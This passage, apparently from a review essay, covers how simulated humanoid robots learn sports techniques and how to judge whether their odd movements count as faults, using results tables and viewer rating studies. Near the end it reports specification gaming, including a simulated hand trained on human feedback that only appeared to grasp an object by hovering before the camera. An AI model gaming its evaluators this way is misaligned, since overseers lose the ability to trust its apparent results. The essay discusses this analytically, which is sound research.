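|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human data | 79.0% | 0% | 25.1% | 53.9% |
| AMP | 84.6% | 38.4% | 0% | 46.2% |
| Full method | 88.3% | 34.6% | 32.9% | 20.8% |

The agent without human data returned most shuttlecocks, but it jumped for about two-thirds of its successful returns and never played an ordinary forehand. Its average joint acceleration was 74% higher than the full method's, and it used about a third more torque.

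It was also much less human-like, with a movement distance of 1,227 compared with 43 for the full method. Unlike the acceleration and torque comparisons, this one is biased towards the full method, because Cui and colleagues measured the distance from strokes that their own system had produced in its first stage.

A few recordings can be worse than none if the agent has to stay close to them. Without the extra variations on each stroke, the agent returned only 57% of serves and played no backhands. The final training stage, which encouraged natural use of the strokes, lowered the return rate by less than a percentage point from 89.2%.

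The physical robot returned 89.4% of shots in 20 rallies with people. It averaged 8.42 successful returns in a row, with a longest run of 23. The researchers removed the net for safety and to keep the shuttlecock visible to the tracking cameras.

### The robot, the posture penalties and the recordings

These studies only partly separate the three influences on technique. The robot's limits are the easiest to judge, because the agents with and without human data used the same simulated G1. In tennis and badminton, the agents without human data still moved very differently from people, so a body with a real robot's joints and motors is not enough to produce human-like movement.

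Preparing an agent for the real world was not enough to make its movements humanlike either. Cheng and colleagues varied the friction and the weight of the robot's parts, delayed its motors and pushed it every few seconds during training. The task-only tennis player's movements were still about 20 times as far from the human data as FMP's, although such disturbances might be expected to eliminate strange, fragile movements, much as Heess and colleagues hoped varied terrain would.

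Hardware can limit technique, however. Hu and colleagues believe the T1's four-joint arm restricted the strokes PACE could learn, since a human arm has seven independent motions, three of them at the wrist. They did not test this with a different arm.

The effect of posture penalties is harder to determine because none of these studies removes only the penalties. Shao and colleagues' reward includes points for an upright trunk and penalties for hard landings, abrupt commands and moving upper-body joints away from a default pose. If one shoulder joint is 2 radians (about 115 degrees) from that pose, the agent loses 0.4 points per decision. A good kick can earn up to 10 points, so the penalty discourages unnecessary arm movements without preventing useful ones.

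The agent without human data apparently had these posture terms too, which could explain why it was almost as close to the unfamiliar recordings as SoccerBot was. The task-only tennis player, whose reward penalised abrupt commands but not unusual postures, was much further from human movement than FMP. This fits the idea that simple posture terms can replace some human data, but the evidence is weak because the two studies tested different sports and measured distance differently.

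Such reward terms were less effective in badminton. Cui and colleagues' reward favours an upright body and penalises abrupt commands, rapid stepping and unnecessary jumps. The agent trained without human data probably had the same reward, but it still jumped often and moved abruptly.

The evidence is strongest for the recordings, because these comparisons add or remove them directly. The recordings consistently made agents move more like the training examples and helped them learn dribbling and a wider range of strokes. Their effect on success depended on the skill and the method. For instance, SoccerBot was worse at trapping than the agent without human data, and AMP was far worse.

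All these comparisons took place in simulation. In tennis, football and badminton, the only agents the researchers ran on the physical robot were those trained with human data, so it is unclear whether the badminton agent that jumped for most of its returns could have stayed on its feet outside the simulator.

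## When is an unfamiliar technique a fault, and how can anyone tell?

An unfamiliar technique is a fault if it does not serve its designers' purpose, which may be to produce a lifelike animation, a working robot or a lesson for athletes. Measures of human likeness can show how far a movement is from what people usually do, but an odd movement is not necessarily a fault. The Fosbury flop would have scored poorly on most of these measures in 1960, before it became the standard high jump technique.

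SMPLOlympics reports numerical scores only for task results. Luo and colleagues judge human likeness by eye, which isn't precise enough to tell whether one agent is slightly more human-like than another.

### What the measures miss

The simplest measure is the average distance between the joints of a simulated body and those in a recording. This works well if the agent is supposed to copy a particular clip. But a good jump that starts half a second after the recorded one scores badly, and so does any new technique. The Fréchet distance compares whole collections of movements, which avoids the timing problem, but it can't rate a single movement, as Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025) point out in *PP-Motion*.

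A classifier can estimate whether a movement came from a person. *I-Robot* presents one for detecting robots that pass for people in surveillance footage, covering 38 humanoid robots and 11 kinds of action. Such a classifier could recognise a robot by its motor jitter, which has little to do with technique.

Effort and joint loads are more useful for judging whether a person could perform a movement. In *MyoChallenge 2025*, the table tennis players differed greatly in muscle effort, which would have been hard to see on video. But low effort doesn't make a movement human-like, since standing still takes very little. Luo and colleagues report neither effort nor joint torques for their agents.

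Zhao and colleagues tested how well several measures agree with people and with physics. They used computer-generated movements that had not gone through a physics simulator. People had already looked at these in sets of four and picked out the best or worst. The researchers then trained a simulated body to imitate each movement as closely as it could, and calculated

physical error = size of (original movement − simulated movement)

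If a character floats above the ground, for example, the simulated body can't copy it exactly, so the error is large.

| Measure | Agreement with people's choices | Correlation with physical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average joint distance from a recording | 62.7% | 0.47 |
| Sliding feet | 52.5% | 0.22 |
| Floating | 55.1% | 0.38 |
| Scorer trained on people's choices | 85.1% | 0.33 |
| PP-Motion, trained on choices and physics | 85.2% | 0.73 |

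Checking for sliding feet is almost useless as a measure of what looks good, because it agrees with people about as often as guessing would, roughly half the time. The scorer trained on people's choices predicts those choices well but is poor at judging whether a movement is physically plausible. PP-Motion does well on both, as expected from its training, but its agreement with people fell to 68.8% on movements from another generator.

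Physical error would be of little use for judging the agents in SMPLOlympics, because their movements already follow a simulator's physics. Zhao and colleagues used the same simulator, Isaac Gym. If their simulated body is as strong as the SMPLOlympics humanoid, a 4-metre leap would need hardly any correction.

### Asking viewers

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Motion Turing Test*, asked 30 people to rate 1,000 five-second clips, half of people and half of humanoid robots. Software transferred the movement in every clip to the same plain body model, so raters couldn't recognize a robot by its metal shell. They scored each clip from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a person). Each rater spent about 17 hours on this.

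| Movement | People | Real robots | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 1.97 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.45 |
| Kicking a ball | 3.93 | 1.79 | 2.70 |
| Table tennis | 4.33 | 2.09 | not reported |
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | not reported |

The robots came closest to people in gentler activities and were furthest behind in jumping. Real people didn't get perfect ratings either, so a robot's rating is meaningful only when compared with the rating for people doing the same activity.

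The simulated robots' scores are surprisingly low, given that their movements began as recordings of people, which other researchers had transferred to a robot's body. No agent had invented a technique, yet the jumps scored less than half as high as human ones. The transfer may have made the movement stiffer, and the software that estimated poses from video may have added errors. *ECHO-G* (2026) found something similar for the gestures people make while speaking. Its 45 viewers rated recorded gestures 2.67 out of 5 for human likeness after their transfer to a simulated Unitree G1, compared with 3.45 for gestures from a generative model. A low rating therefore doesn't prove that the technique is strange.

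Viewers also disagree with one another. In *Towards Motion Turing Test* (2026), Li and colleagues excluded five raters whose scores were far from the average and who ranked the clips differently. According to the supplement, the other 25 had an average rank correlation of only 0.55 with the group's average scores, where 1 would mean the same ranking. All the raters were students and researchers aged 20 to 30. The ratings for people deliberately moving like robots partly overlapped with those for real robots.

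A crudely drawn figure may also hide faults that would be obvious on a lifelike body. In *Reality Check* (2026), replacing recorded gestures with synthetic ones lowered one set of ratings by 1.81 standard deviations for a realistic avatar but only 0.75 for a stick figure.

Other studies suggest ways to judge technique in simulated sport. In *Learning Physics-Based Full-Body Human Reaching and Grasping from Brief Walking References* (2025), 100 volunteers compared videos side by side, each filmed from three viewpoints. In *LYRIC* (2026), 14 participants answered separate questions about which character had best followed the instruction and which had moved most naturally, and they could answer "neither". Luo and colleagues could run such a study fairly easily, since their agents' movements already fit the SMPL body and wouldn't need to be estimated from video.

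Some human sports also rely on observers to judge technique. In race walking, according to NBC Olympics, six to nine judges look for a bent knee or a visible loss of contact with the ground, and warnings from three of them disqualify an athlete. Checking for these two faults is a much narrower task than judging whether a movement looks human.

Li and colleagues also trained a network to predict their viewers' scores. Its rank correlation with the average ratings was 0.68, while that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, was at most 0.23. They suggest using the network as a reward for training robots, but agents can exploit human judgement as well. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand trained with human feedback to grasp an object. The hand hovered between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. A high jumper trained on viewers'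 scores might likewise learn a jump that looks good only from the camera's angle.

### Gaming or innovation?

People can agree that a technique is unlike anything athletes do and still disagree about whether it is a fault. Some would call it specification gaming if it earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Others would say that an agent that obeys every stated rule has solved the task it was given, and may have found something new.

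Krakovna and colleagues see merit in both views. If researchers only want to test a learning algorithm, they consider a loophole "a good sign", because the algorithm has found a new way to meet its objective. If they want a red block on top of a blue one, a robot arm that flips the red block over has failed. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with Move 37, played by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished experts, but it helped AlphaGo win, which was what its designers wanted. They place unwanted loopholes and inventive solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to tell them apart.

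Anyone who accuses an agent of gaming a task needs to say what the designers wanted and didn't get. Otherwise, "gaming" may just mean that the result surprised the designers. SMPLOlympics has several aims, including human-like movement and new techniques, so whether the 4-metre jump counts as gaming depends on which aim has priority.

A technique that breaks no rule can still be a fault, because the designers may have overlooked a rule they needed. Krakovna and colleagues count both the reward and the training environment as part of the task's specification. On this view, if the aim was to find techniques for people, joints of superhuman strength are a mistake in the specification, even if the reward is perfect. The agent can then follow every rule and still learn a technique that people can't use.

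### Four practical tests

Researchers can make progress without settling what the designers intended, by asking four more specific questions about a technique.

- **Would the sport's real rules allow it?** A technique that breaks them can't be an innovation in that sport, though it might still be useful elsewhere.
- **Could a person's muscles produce it?** This requires joint torques and speeds, compared with measurements of athletes. A technique that needs more strength may be excellent for a robot.
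- **Does it survive a change of simulator or settings?** Failure with smaller time steps points to an error in the simulated physics, while failure after a change in friction or starting position may only mean that the agent is fragile.
- **Does it work on hardware?** Success on a physical robot rules out a simulator error, but failure could simply mean that the motors are too weak.

Agents often perform worse when conditions change, even when nobody accuses them of cheating. In the table tennis track of *MyoChallenge 2025*, the 11 teams that beat the baseline in the fixed first phase averaged 76.3%. When the incoming balls varied more, the nine teams that scored at all averaged 30.6%. Because a drop like this doesn't by itself show that a technique is a fault, researchers should also retrain the agent under the new conditions. If the same technique appears again, it is less likely to be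 an accident of the original settings.

### The high jumper, the golfer and the hurdler

Applied to three task-only agents from SMPLOlympics, the tests give these results:

| Agent | Real rules | Human strength | Changed simulator | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High jumper, about 4 m | Unknown | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| Golfer using its pelvis | No | Probably | Not reported | Not reported |
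| Bouncing hurdler | Probably, if it stays up | Unknown | Not reported | Not reported |

The high jumper's take-off is far too fast for a person, so its leap is no use to athletes. A record of which feet touched the ground would show whether it takes off from one foot, as the rules require. The simulated event is stricter than the real one about touching the bar. According to NBC Olympics, an attempt fails if the bar doesn't stay on its supports, so an athlete may brush it, while SMPLOlympics ends the attempt at any touch. If the leap doesn't depend on a simulator error, it is best described as a solution for a much stronger body.

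The golfer is the easiest to judge. Golf requires a player to strike the ball with the head of the club, and this agent never did. It also missed most of the available reward, so it failed to learn the task and isn't a good example of gaming the reward.

The hurdler is harder to classify. No hurdling rule prescribes a stride, so bouncing is probably legal if the runner goes over every hurdle and stays in its lane. Its running speed is within human reach, but the bounces might need more strength than human legs have, and nobody has published the torques needed to check. Its clearest fault is that it often fails to finish. If further training made the hurdler reliable without changing the bounce, the case for calling the bounce an innovation would be much stronger.

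*HumanoidOlympics* trains new agents for its simulated Unitree robots, so its results don't show whether the original techniques would survive a change of body or settings. It also leaves out domain randomization, which varies properties such as friction and weight during training to prepare an agent for the real world. The project page reports no trials on physical robots.

### What the technique is for

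Animators usually want movement that viewers recognise, so viewers' ratings matter more to them than joint torques. The bouncing hurdler would look wrong in a realistic athletics game even if it won every race. It might suit a cartoon, and the 4-metre leap could suit a superhero.

A robot's designers can accept an unfamiliar gait if the robot stays upright, doesn't damage itself or anyone nearby, and uses little energy. They may even prefer one, since there is no particular reason for a machine with different joints and weight to run like a person. They would consider the hurdler's falls a more serious fault than its style.

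Sports scientists need techniques that a human body can perform, and a technique that looks human may not qualify. *MyoChallenge 2025* separates the aim of copying human-like motion from the aim of understanding how muscles produce it. An agent could imitate an athlete's stroke convincingly while using joint torques that would injure a real arm. But a strange-looking jump by a simulated body with realistic muscles and tendons could be worth showing to a coach, who could have an athlete try parts of it at a low height.
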